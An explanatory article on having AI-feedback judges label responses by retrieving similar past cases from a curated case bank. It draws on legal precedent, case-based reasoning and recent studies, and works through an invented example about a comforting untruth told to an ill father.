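# Judging AI responses by retrieving similar past cases

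## What it means to judge a response by looking up past cases

Developers often train language models on labels from another language model, which acts as the judge. This practice is called AI feedback. Developers can give the judge a standard to apply in the form of written principles, a few worked examples that stay the same for every case, or a few past decisions retrieved from a store because they most resemble the case at hand. People have long worked from similar past decisions in law, and more recently in artificial intelligence. In AI feedback, this method is most attractive for moral questions, where written principles often leave the answer open.

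### How AI feedback trains a model

Suppose a user's father is ill but mentally competent, and the father's dog has died. The user asks an AI assistant to write a message telling the father that the dog is well. The assistant drafts two responses. Response 1 is the message the user asked for, and Response 2 offers a gentle, truthful message instead. Someone has to label one response as better before the pair can be used to train the assistant.

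In AI feedback, a language model labels the responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) prompted their judge with instructions, sometimes a few labelled examples, and then the conversation with both responses, and asked for the number of the better one. They used the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as a graded label, say 60 to 40, which preserves uncertainty that a single verdict would lose. Judges also tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

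Labels on pairs cannot steer training by themselves, because the model in training (the policy model) keeps writing new responses that nobody has compared. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and labels, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

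P(y₁ is better than y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted odds depend only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the judge's labels as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy model so that its responses get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. If the judge keeps preferring responses like Response 1, the reward model will give kind but untrue statements higher scores and the policy model will write more of them, including in conversations that no judge labelled.

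Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. Instead, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This avoids a known weakness of reward models, which become less accurate as the policy model's responses grow less like those the reward model was trained on.

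AI feedback works well for ordinary safety. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, human raters judged 88% of a model's responses harmless after it was trained with a reward model built on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either. Using human raters as the standard seems reasonable for plainly harmful answers, but it is much less clear what a rater's verdict on the message to the father would prove.

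### What written principles leave open

Moral judgments can't be checked the way sums and code can. Nothing that happens after the father reads his message will show which label was correct. Developers mostly respond by writing principles down. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the training program picks one principle at random from a list, and a model compares two responses against it (He, Nadeem and colleagues, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For the father's message, the random pick could determine which response is preferred. A principle about honesty favours Response 2, one about doing what the user asks favours Response 1, and one about kindness favours whichever response the judge rates as kinder.

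Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion. To measure it, they took 21 principles that an Anthropic project had gathered from the public. For each pair of responses in two public safety datasets, they had GPT-4o determine which response each principle favoured. The principles are in consensus on a pair when at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict when two favour different responses, and they are indifferent when none favours either. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. They don't determine which response to choose in those pairs, and they leave the annotator even more freedom when they are indifferent.

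More surprisingly, human annotators sometimes picked the response that the principles opposed even in cases of consensus, where the principles leave no room for discretion. This happened in 28.9% of those pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, it happened in 14% to 20%, depending on whether the annotators were rating safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Anthropic had largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions, so they were not breaking rules they had been given, and some of the gap may come from GPT-4o misreading a principle. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat existing human labels as the correct answers.

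Even when principles do not conflict, judges have to interpret them, and they do so differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three frontier models of that year check 5,000 responses for compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Each model had the full spec, but any two of them agreed on only 68–77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

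One of the disputed responses gave a home-schooling parent a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. Both judges had the same text on accuracy, which did not settle whether an omission can violate it. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so everyday requests would probably produce less disagreement, although moral questions are fairly similar to those scenarios.

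He and colleagues found a similar spread with real conversations. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and had five open-weight judges apply each rule to 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Part of this disagreement may come from rules that are barely relevant to the conversation. For example, one rule requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a soup recipe.

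The wording of the rules alone can also change a judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe under a written rule set. They reworded the rule set, had three annotators confirm that the rewrites kept the meaning, and counted the verdicts that changed, subtracting the changes that appear when the same prompt is rerun. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front changed 9.1% of one judge's verdicts beyond this rerun noise. Depending on the judge, 18–43% of all the changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. The judges did take the rules into account, since switching from a strict to a lenient version changed 32–71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

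There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this test. It covered agent safety, so it is only indirect evidence about moral questions, and its four main judges were small, cheap models. The one frontier judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts under equivalent rewrites than on plain reruns. Of its changes, 31% were on clear cases, but with no excess over reruns, those look like ordinary noise. Sensitivity to wording may well decrease as judges improve. Better reading helps less with the discretion that Buyl and colleagues describe, because a judge that understands "be honest" and "be kind" perfectly still has to choose between them when they conflict.

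### From precedent to the case bank

Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that a repository of cases gives an AI more specific guidance than principles do, because developers no longer have to rely on the model's understanding of what a principle means in the abstract. Judging by past cases still involves discretion, since someone had to decide those cases and someone or something has to determine which of them resemble the new one.

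Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, have long judged new cases by looking up past ones. Under the modern doctrine of stare decisis, a court must follow an earlier binding decision when the facts are the same, even if that decision was wrong, unless the court has the power to overrule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that, because no two cases have identical facts, theorists speak of cases that are the same "in all relevant respects", which leaves open what makes a respect relevant.

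A court can also distinguish an earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. In the encyclopedia's example, a court has ruled that a person who was wrongly given trust property by a trustee must hand it back. A later court may let a recipient keep such property because she had already relied on the gift, for instance by using it as security for a loan. The later ruling must retain every factor in the earlier one, add the new factor, and still fit the result of the earlier case. Within those limits the court is free to narrow the earlier ruling, so the formal rules alone do not guarantee that the new factor ought to matter.

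Computer scientists took up this idea in the 1980s and called it case-based reasoning. One early program, CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails, and retain what may be useful next time. Its first example is a physician who is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses the diagnosis and treatment. The earlier case helps only if the physician remembered it because of important symptoms rather than, say, hair colour.

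Lawyers and computer scientists also met directly. HYPO, a program from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, used precedents to build arguments for both parties to a dispute. A judge in AI feedback has a blunter job, since training needs a label. With a case bank, meaning a stored collection of past cases and their decisions, it can produce one in five steps:

1. Describe the query case. The judge or another program writes down the prompt and the response, or both responses, in the form that the stored cases use. This step already involves choices. A description of the father's case might mention that he is mentally competent, or it might leave that out.
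2. Embed the description. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Texts that the model treats as alike lie close together.
3. Fetch the k nearest cases. A search program measures the distance from the query case to the stored cases and returns the closest ones. The number k is the retrieval window.
4. Decide which cases apply. A retrieved case is only a candidate. The judge accepts it as a precedent if its circumstances are substantially similar and its decision supports a like decision now, and distinguishes it if some critical fact differs.
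5. Produce the label. Where precedents are binding, the label must follow from the decisions in the accepted cases. Where they are advisory, the judge weighs them and may still depart from them.

The first four steps correspond to what Aamodt and Plaza call retrieval, which for them includes choosing among the candidates from a first search. The fifth step is reuse. Revising and retaining come later, when someone checks the label and decides whether to add the new case to the bank.

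A separate fourth step is useful, even though a developer could paste the retrieved cases into the prompt and ask for a label, because past cases do not affect a model in one uniform way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that the cases' recorded outcomes and their facts pushed a model's decisions in opposite directions. An explicit list of accepted precedents also gives a human reviewer something to check.

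The retrieval, selection and decision steps follow the procedure in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023). In tests on Reddit moderation and toxicity rating, this procedure matched the decisions of four out of five groups better than written guidelines did. Past cases can therefore help apply a group's standards to new decisions, at least in those two tasks. The tests don't establish whether past cases would do the same for moral judgments of AI responses. They also could not show that a group's standards were good, because the group's own verdicts served as the correct answers.

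### Five cases for the father's message

Suppose that the case bank for the father's message, as invented as the message itself, holds five decisions.

| Case | Facts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comforting a dementia patient who asks after a dead spouse | Untruth allowed |
| B | Hiding a terminal diagnosis from a mentally competent patient | Wrong |
| C | Telling a pet insurer that a dead dog is alive | Wrong |
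| D | Writing a condolence card for a dog | Fine |
| E | Telling a lie to protect a surprise party | Fine |

Cases C and D share many words with the query case. In both, a dog has died and a person wants to tell someone something about it, and C contains the same false statement. But C is about deceiving a company over an insurance policy, and D involves no untruth.

Cases A and B mention no animals, but they raise the same moral question as the father's case, whether one may keep painful news from a sick person to spare them distress. Their verdicts are opposite, and the obvious difference between them is the patient's mental competence. The father is competent, like the patient in B. A judge that accepts B as a precedent and distinguishes A will label Response 2 as better. If the judge overlooks the father's competence and accepts A instead, it will label Response 1 as better.

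Case E is harder to place. It involves a lie told to benefit the person deceived, but that person will find out at the party and will probably be glad. The father might never find out, or might not be glad if he did.

If the judge is given only the two most similar cases, an embedding that mostly tracked vocabulary would select C and D and leave out A and B.

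## What the case bank stores and how it is kept up to date

The five cases about the father's message each had a line of facts and a short decision. A judge could work from these but could not tell why the patient's competence mattered in case B, whether the decision still stands, or whether a person or a model made it. A usable case bank needs to record these details too.

### The record of a single case

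Here is how case B might look with every field filled in. The details are invented.

| Field | Case B | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A son hides a terminal diagnosis from his mother, who is mentally competent | The search compares them with the query case, and the judge checks them for critical differences |
| Decision | Wrong | Points the label one way or the other |
| Reasons | She still had choices to make that depended on knowing | Show which facts the decision rested on |
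| Embedding | A list of several hundred numbers | Lets the search program find the case |
| Date | March 2025 | Shows which of two conflicting decisions is later |
| Who decided | A panel of five people | Keeps human decisions apart from the judge's own |

The embedding should normally come from the facts alone, because the query case has no decision or reasons yet. It also depends on the model that produced it, so a developer who switches embedding models has to recompute the embedding for every entry.

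The reasons matter most when the judge has to decide whether a case applies. Two versions of B could record the same facts and decision but give different reasons. If hiding the diagnosis was wrong because the mother still had choices to make, B is a weaker precedent for the father, since a dog's death leaves him little to decide. If it was wrong because competent adults are entitled to the truth from their families, B applies in full.

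Some software already records who made each assessment. In *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, a guide from the data software company Databricks, each stored assessment has a value, a written rationale and a source tag. The code in *Alinhar juízes com humanos*, a Portuguese version of the guide, uses that tag to distinguish human assessments from an LLM judge's.

### Building a bank from nothing

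Someone has to decide the first cases in the bank. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a four-step process for doing so and tried it on requests for legal advice.

The case bank began with 33 seed questions, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that has millions of American users, sells user data and runs advertisements. The owner asked what the company's legal strategy should cover.

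Next, 20 legal experts met in six online workshops to review the seed questions alongside five styles of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which styles were appropriate and which features of the case affected that judgment. Feng and colleagues call these features key dimensions. For the game company, the key dimensions included where it operates, whether minors play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

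In the third step, GPT-4 wrote variants of a case. Its prompt contained the case, one dimension to vary and the number of variants wanted. When asked for three variants on the advertisers' data collection, it wrote one in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data but don't share it, and one in which they share it with the company.

In the last step, crowd workers rate each of the five responses from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. They can also edit the variants, which catches nonsensical details the model introduced. The edited cases then go back for rating.

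The third step looks especially useful for moral cases. Experts in medical ethics would probably name mental competence as a dimension of case B, and a model could then write versions in which the mother is fully competent, confused on some days, or in late dementia. Rating all the versions would show roughly where the verdict changes, which a judge needs to know when choosing between cases A and B.

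Feng and colleagues warn that some cases make weak precedents, either because key details are missing or because people don't much care about the outcome. Cases that people care about strongly but disagree on need different treatment. An average rating of 3 can mean that every rater was lukewarm, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. A bank of moral cases should therefore keep the individual ratings, or at least their spread.

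The paper describes a process for building a repository and leaves testing how well models use it to later work. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author has since begun working with the team, still describes grounding a model's outputs in the repository as the next step.

### Adding cases instead of retraining

Content moderation provides better evidence that a growing bank helps. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a system that classifies prompts, mostly the kind people give to image generators, as safe or unsafe. Each entry in its bank holds a prompt, a label, an embedding and an explanation.

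The bank consists of two libraries, one of safe prompts and one of unsafe prompts. The researchers built them from a training set of 61,128 prompts sorted by concept. For each concept, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the safe prompts into seven groups and kept the example at the centre of each group. They did the same with the unsafe prompts, which gave 7,050 entries in all. A large model, Llama-3-70B, then generated a short explanation for each entry, given its label. When a new prompt arrives, the system retrieves the two nearest entries from each library, and a smaller model trained for this task classifies the prompt using those four entries.

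Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall but lowers precision. The area sums up this trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

On prompts like those in its training data, the system scored 1.000, but so did a version without retrieval. On an unfamiliar dataset called I2P++, the system scored 0.229 with only its original library, whose cases came from a different area. This was lower than the 0.377 it scored with no retrieved cases. The researchers then added 1,691 entries from outside datasets, including a separate portion of I2P++, and the score rose to 0.791 without any retraining.

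To test the effect of size, the researchers also added smaller selections of the outside entries. The score was 0.548 with 212 outside entries, 0.634 with 425 and 0.685 with 850. More than half of the total gain came from the first 212. When the researchers averaged over the plain prompts and eight disguised versions, with changes such as typos and split words, scores were lower but followed the same pattern, rising from 0.235 to 0.677.

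These figures probably overstate the benefit of retrieval. The new entries came from the same sources as the test prompts, so a larger library also meant closer matches. Every safe prompt in I2P++ is a caption from a collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones come from a different dataset, so a search that only recognised the style of a photo caption would often find the right label. Style would be less useful for moral cases, since two cases could be written in the same style and have opposite verdicts. The experiment is good evidence for adding cases from the area where the judge will work, but weaker evidence that a larger library helps regardless of what it contains.

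The labels also need to be correct. Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the original library, removed the explanations and ran the test again. The classifier then called 99.49% of the safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts safe. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the underlying model's earlier safety training. If a model has no firm leaning on a moral question, a wrong decision in the bank would probably sway it easily in either direction.

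### Whether reasons improve on bare labels

The explanations stored with cases can be worthless. In one example from Class-RAG, the retrieved cases include several nearly identical sentences about a surgeon's steady or confident hand. One is labeled unsafe on the grounds that describing surgery may trigger self-harm, while another is labeled safe because the description is neutral and professional. The model that wrote these explanations was given the label beforehand and generated a justification for it each time. In another example, one entry contains a software error message instead of an explanation.

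It is safer to base guidelines on the decisions of the people who judged the cases. *CyberJurors* (2026) builds its bank from e-commerce disputes in which 17 human jurors each gave a decision and a rationale, and a language model condenses these into a guideline for each case.

Even good reasons might add little if the judge can infer them from the labels. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared labels with and without reasons. One model answered a question, and a critic model that had the correct answer wrote a critique. The critique restated the correct answer, explained why it was right in this instance, and drew a lesson for similar questions. The critic had to restate the answer first because critics otherwise tended to defend their own mistaken view. For each new question, the first model then received the five most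 similar past questions, with either their labels alone or both their labels and critiques.

The largest gain from critiques was 24.8 percentage points, for one model on one task. Mixtral 8x22B, sorting five items by three conditions, rose from 60.8% to 85.6% with critiques by a stronger model and a summary of general lessons. Presenting the work at the CAIS conference, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that the best strategy using models' own critiques gained an average of 4.6 points over retrieval with labels alone, with wide variation between models and subjects.

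Four tasks asked whether a particular user would choose a game, book, anime or film. These were the tasks closest to moral judgment, since nobody can look up the answer. Critiques helped GPT-4o-mini on three of the four. Two weaker models did worse with their own critiques than with labels alone in seven of eight comparisons.

Hassell and colleagues also measured how easily critiques swayed the models. They gave a model a critique written for the correct answer, then one written for a wrong answer, and subtracted its accuracy with the second from its accuracy with the first. On the questions of taste, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini scored close to the maximum of 100, which means they followed almost any critique, right or wrong. Those critiques were about the same question the model was answering, so a critique of a similar case would sway the models less. But a persuasive reason for a bad decision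 is still a hazard in a moral case bank.

Databricks' *MemAlign*, released in 2026, stores human feedback in two memories. One holds general principles, such as judging safety by intent and not just by language, which a language model distils from experts' comments. The other holds individual cases, particularly ones the judge got wrong. For each query case, the judge receives all the principles and the most similar stored cases.

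The developer reports that removing either memory made the judge worse on one dataset, which covers whether a response interprets technical terms correctly. Written feedback worked slightly better than labels alone with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. On preference pairs, including some from PKU-SafeRLHF, MemAlign performed about as well as methods that automatically rewrite the judge's prompt.

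The cases mattered more in a second test, also from Databricks. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues had experts and judges score 50 data-analysis notebooks. MemAlign cut the gap between judge and experts by 89% on how a notebook handled missing data. Using the principles without the cases did not shrink that gap, and it made the judge significantly worse on two other criteria where the judge had already been close to the experts. The researchers had expected 50 notebooks to be too few for useful retrieval.

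The one exception was data exploration, where the human annotators disagreed most and removing the cases may have helped. Moral judgments are more like data exploration than like handling missing data, so the strong results on the other criteria may not carry over to them. Neither Databricks nor Hassell and colleagues tested whether reasons help a judge set aside a case that does not apply, which is the main use of reasons in the father's case.

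### Overruled, conflicting and duplicate cases

A case bank that was accurate when people built it can become inaccurate. Developers may reconsider a stored decision or change their rule set, and then want to overrule the decision. Courts do this when they declare that an earlier decision should no longer be followed as binding precedent. The search program will still retrieve the overruled case, because that case is as similar to new cases as before.

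Leaving the judge to work out from the text whether a case has been overruled would be risky. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions and asked whether each had overruled a particular earlier case. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 gave it for 75% of 236 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 42%. Newer models would probably do better, and records in a case bank are far shorter than those opinions, which had a median length of 17,607 words. Still, a status field takes almost no effort to add, and with it the judge doesn't have to infer the answer.

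Marking a case as overruled has advantages over deleting it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, designed a memory for AI agents that keeps an outdated record, marks it as superseded, and follows links to other records that relied on it. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the memory keeps the old address for questions about the past and flags conclusions drawn from it for checking. On 300 test questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when the researchers switched off the link-following, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, so the test does not show that a program could find them.

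A case bank can include a field listing the precedents that each decision relied on. If developers overrule case B, they can find every later decision that relied on B, along with any principle distilled from B. MemAlign uses the simpler method of deletion. According to its documentation, MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, a developer can select outdated feedback and remove what the judge learned from it. Deletion may be unavoidable for privacy reasons, but it removes the explanation for labels the judge has already produced. When a rule changes, developers can also relabel the old cases it affects.

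Conflicts between cases need more care. *Failures Pave the Way* (2023) describes a collection of rules in which a language model compares each new rule with similar old ones and, if two are identical or contradictory, keeps only the new one. When the collection gets too large, the program drops the least recently used rules. This approach makes sense if users' requirements keep changing, but it could do real damage in a moral case bank. Cases A and B appear to contradict each other until someone notices the difference in competence, and a program that kept only the later case would lose that distinction. A person should review such a pair before either case is deleted. Dropping cases for lack of use could also do harm, because the only precedent for a rare situation will seldom be used.

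Older work on case-based reasoning has a more suitable test for deciding which cases to delete. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) credits Barry Smyth and Mark Keane with deletion strategies that take account of the bank's competence, meaning its ability to solve the problems it is meant for. By that standard, a case can be deleted if others fully cover it but should be kept if no other case covers it.

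Near-duplicates are the obvious entries to remove. They fill the retrieval window with repetitions, and if the judge counts votes, it counts one decision several times. Keeping only the centre of each cluster, as in Class-RAG, solves this, but it could also remove the variants that Feng and colleagues deliberately create, which differ in a single fact and would have very similar embeddings. Two entries are safe to merge only if their decisions agree and the facts that differ are irrelevant to those decisions.

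Unequal numbers per label cause a related problem. If nine in ten stored cases end in "fine", most retrieved cases will too, whatever the query. Databricks' guide recommends that at least 30% of examples be negative. Class-RAG keeps a separate library for each label and always retrieves two cases from each, even when one library holds nothing relevant. For a garbled prompt about a clock tower, the nearest "unsafe" entries were about old men, one telling tales and the other hobbling with a cane. A judge given a fixed number of cases per label must therefore be free to reject all of them.

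### Adding the judge's own verdicts

The easiest way to enlarge the bank is to store every verdict the judge produces. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested the same idea on three AI agents: one answered questions about health records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks from its memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for what to store.

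| Added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every new case was worse than storing none, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The agent therefore copied old mistakes and stored each copy as another example to follow. Having a language model approve cases before they were stored helped a great deal with health records but hurt with driving.

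A model's approval can be enough in some settings. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes an agent that answered questions about company data using stored conversations, which a language model had filtered for helpfulness. With 62 records, its score rose from 2.5% to over 50%, compared with 33% for instructions written by experts. But the agent mostly needed to learn which tables held which data, and moral verdicts are not facts of that kind. The same team also saw agents cite incorrect notebooks from their own earlier runs and reuse the results with more confidence than before.

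Deleting a mistake may not undo it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that derive general rules from their own past runs. A faulty rule affects later runs, so the agent may derive the same fault from them again after someone deletes the rule. Agents that kept only records of their runs and wrote guidance afresh for each task succeeded on 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 49.3% for agents that stored both records and rules. Databricks found that principles and cases work best together, which seems to contradict this result, but MemAlign's principles come from human feedback rather than from an agent's own behaviour. It would be sensible to distil a case bank's principles only from cases that people decided, and to distil them again when those cases change.

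Checking every entry by hand takes a lot of work. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* describes a way to choose which entries to check, and tests it on stores with up to half of the labels deliberately reversed. A model decides each retrieved case again from the written criteria and reports whether it is confident. Cases get a full check if the model is unsure or if they rank in the top quarter for similarity to the new cases, where an error would do the most harm. Choosing by similarity suits moral cases well, since it needs only a record of which cases the judge retrieves most, but the model's second decision is less useful there because written criteria so often leave the answer open.

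The best rule in Xiong and colleagues' table relied on an answer key, which stood in for a human reviewer. Moral cases have no answer key, so the reviewer has to be a person. Until someone has reviewed a verdict, its "who decided" field should name the judge, and the judge should not treat the verdict as a precedent.

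## What makes two moral cases relevantly similar

A bank of carefully reviewed cases is useful only if the judge can find the right ones. Most people accept that a judge should treat like cases alike, but that principle doesn't settle which similarities matter. The message to the father is similar in subject to case D, the condolence card, which was fine. But the moral question it raises is similar to the one in case B, where hiding the diagnosis was wrong.

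### Why overall similarity is not enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), that any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar conveys nothing until someone names the respect in which they are similar. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may group the bags by colour and shape, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. Once someone has said that two bags weigh the same, calling them similar adds no information.

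Lieven Decock and Igor Douven reply in *Similarity After Goodman* (2010) that this critique is partly right but gives no reason to abandon similarity. They draw on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who treated each thing as a set of features:

sim(x, y) = θ·f(X ∩ Y) − α·f(X − Y) − β·f(Y − X)

Here X and Y are the features of the two things, x and y, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β apply, in that order, to the features x and y share, those only x has, and those only y has. The formula gives a definite result once someone supplies the features and weights. If the features are the words used, the father's message will probably be closest to cases C and D. If the features are who is deceived, about what and why, it will be closest to A and B. Someone therefore still has to answer Goodman's question about respects by choosing which features and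 weights to use.

In law, similarity can also depend on a person's viewpoint and the outcome they want, as Rissland, Ashley and Branting observe in *Case-based reasoning and law* (2006). For example, Ashley (1989) showed in *Defining Salience in Case-Based Arguments* that HYPO, a program that built legal arguments from precedents, could slant its description of a case towards either side.

Slanted descriptions do little harm in court, where an opponent will answer them, but a judge in AI feedback usually has no opponent. If it already leans towards Response 1, it can describe the father's case as comforting a sick man, retrieve case A, and take that as support. Rissland (2006) calls similarity a "Cheshire-cat" notion because it depends on the purpose of the comparison, just as the cat tells Alice that the way she ought to go depends on where she wants to get to. Developers can reduce the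 risk of slanted descriptions by deciding which respects matter before anyone knows which response those respects favour.

### Distance from a clear case

One old way to decide which similarities matter is to begin with cases that nobody disputes. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended this approach in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a history of the method that moral theologians once used for hard questions of conscience. A casuist sorts cases by type, finds a paradigm for each type, and asks how much a new case differs from it. Lying to a frail relative to get their savings would be a paradigm of wrongful deception. As the circumstances gradually become less like that case, the presumption against the lie weakens, until a different paradigm fits better.

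In the 1970s, Jonsen and Toulmin both worked with a US commission on research with human subjects. Its members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. This is encouraging for a case bank because written principles often conflict.

The distance between two cases is harder to specify. Suppose we compare cases on whether the person is competent and whether they have a decision to make that depends on the truth, scoring each as 0 or 1. The dementia patient in case A is at (0, 0), the mother in case B is at (1, 1), and the father is at (1, 0). If competence has weight w₁ and the decision has weight w₂, the father is w₁ away from A and w₂ away from B. He is closer to B only if competence has more weight than the decision.

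Casuistry supplies no such weights. Critics since Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century have accused casuists of picking whichever comparison suits them.

A defender of retrieving similar cases could base the distances between cases on people's own similarity judgments. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) tested a proposal of this kind, which treats moral principles as regions in a space where similar cases lie close together. Critics had objected that the similarity judgments behind the space were underspecified and subjective. Verheyen and Peterson surveyed 475 students in an engineering ethics course about ten cases involving technology, and concluded that the principles can be understood as regions in such a space.

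Their finding suggests that people's sense of moral similarity has some order. It can't show that people consider the right features, and students on the same course may have learned to look for the same ones. A developer who used such a map would be adopting the survey respondents' views of how much each feature matters.

### Shared factors

Factors make explicit the respects in which cases are similar. A factor is a fact that tends to favour one side, such as a signed non-disclosure agreement in a dispute over trade secrets. HYPO used a graded version called a dimension. *Case-based reasoning and law* gives the example of the number of times a company had disclosed its supposed secret. Other things being equal, each further disclosure weakens the company's claim. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presented this approach as suited to fields that lack strong causal theories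 or well-understood regularities, and morality is surely one of them.

The invented cases that involve comfort or kindness might be described as factors as follows. Cases C and D are left out because C is a lie for money and D contains no untruth.

| Case | Factors against the untruth | Factors for the untruth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Spares distress; the person cannot retain the truth | Allowed |
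| B | Competent person; a decision depends on the truth | Spares distress | Wrong |
| E | Competent person | The person will soon learn the truth and be glad | Fine |
| Father's message | Competent person | Spares distress | Open |

Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* summarises the rules for arguing from such a table in CATO, a successor to HYPO that taught law students. One side may cite a past case if its decision favoured that side and the two cases share at least one factor favouring that side. The opponent may answer with a citable case that had the opposite decision. The opponent may also distinguish the cited case by pointing to a factor favouring the first side that the new case lacks, or a factor favouring the opponent that only the new case has.

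Someone arguing for Response 2 can therefore cite B, because the father is competent too. The other side will answer that the mother in B had a decision to make. Someone arguing for Response 1 can cite A, because both untruths spare distress. The other side will answer that the father is competent and can retain the truth. Under these rules, nobody can cite E for Response 1, because the father's message shares none of the factors that favoured the lie about the party.

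HYPO also kept track of near misses, which are dimensions that almost apply to the new case. AcaWiki's *But, see, accord*, a summary of a paper on the program, notes that they are useful because a few additional facts could make them apply. In the father's message, an obvious near miss is whether a decision depends on the truth. One would if he were turning down a place in a care home because it does not take dogs. A judge working from factors would know to look for such a fact in the conversation.

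The weakness is that someone has to write the list of factors, and any factor they leave out cannot affect the comparison. For trade secrets law, they could draw on a body of argued cases, but everyday morality as a whole has nothing as orderly. Asking experts which dimensions matter, as Feng and colleagues did for legal advice, is a workable way to start a list. Reviewers can then add to it, since a verdict that seems wrong to them often indicates a missing factor.

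Factors alone don't settle the father's case. HYPO and CATO generated the debate that two good lawyers might have, but did not decide which side should win. The judge has to produce a label for training, so it needs a way to tell when a precedent decides the case.

### Precedents as priorities among reasons

In the philosopher John Horty's theory, a past decision records that certain reasons outweighed certain others, and later decisions must not contradict that ranking. *A Formal Analysis* sets out the details.

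Let U be the set of factors that the earlier decision rested on, and let Con be the factors in that case that pointed the other way. The decision ranks U above Con. It therefore also ranks any larger set of supporting factors that includes U above any part of Con. Now let F be all the factors in a new case, and F₋ those among them that oppose the earlier decision. The precedent binds when

U ⊆ F and F₋ ⊆ Con

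The new case must contain everything the earlier decision rested on and no opposing factor that the earlier case lacked. A judge that decided such a case the other way would rank the same reasons in the opposite order.

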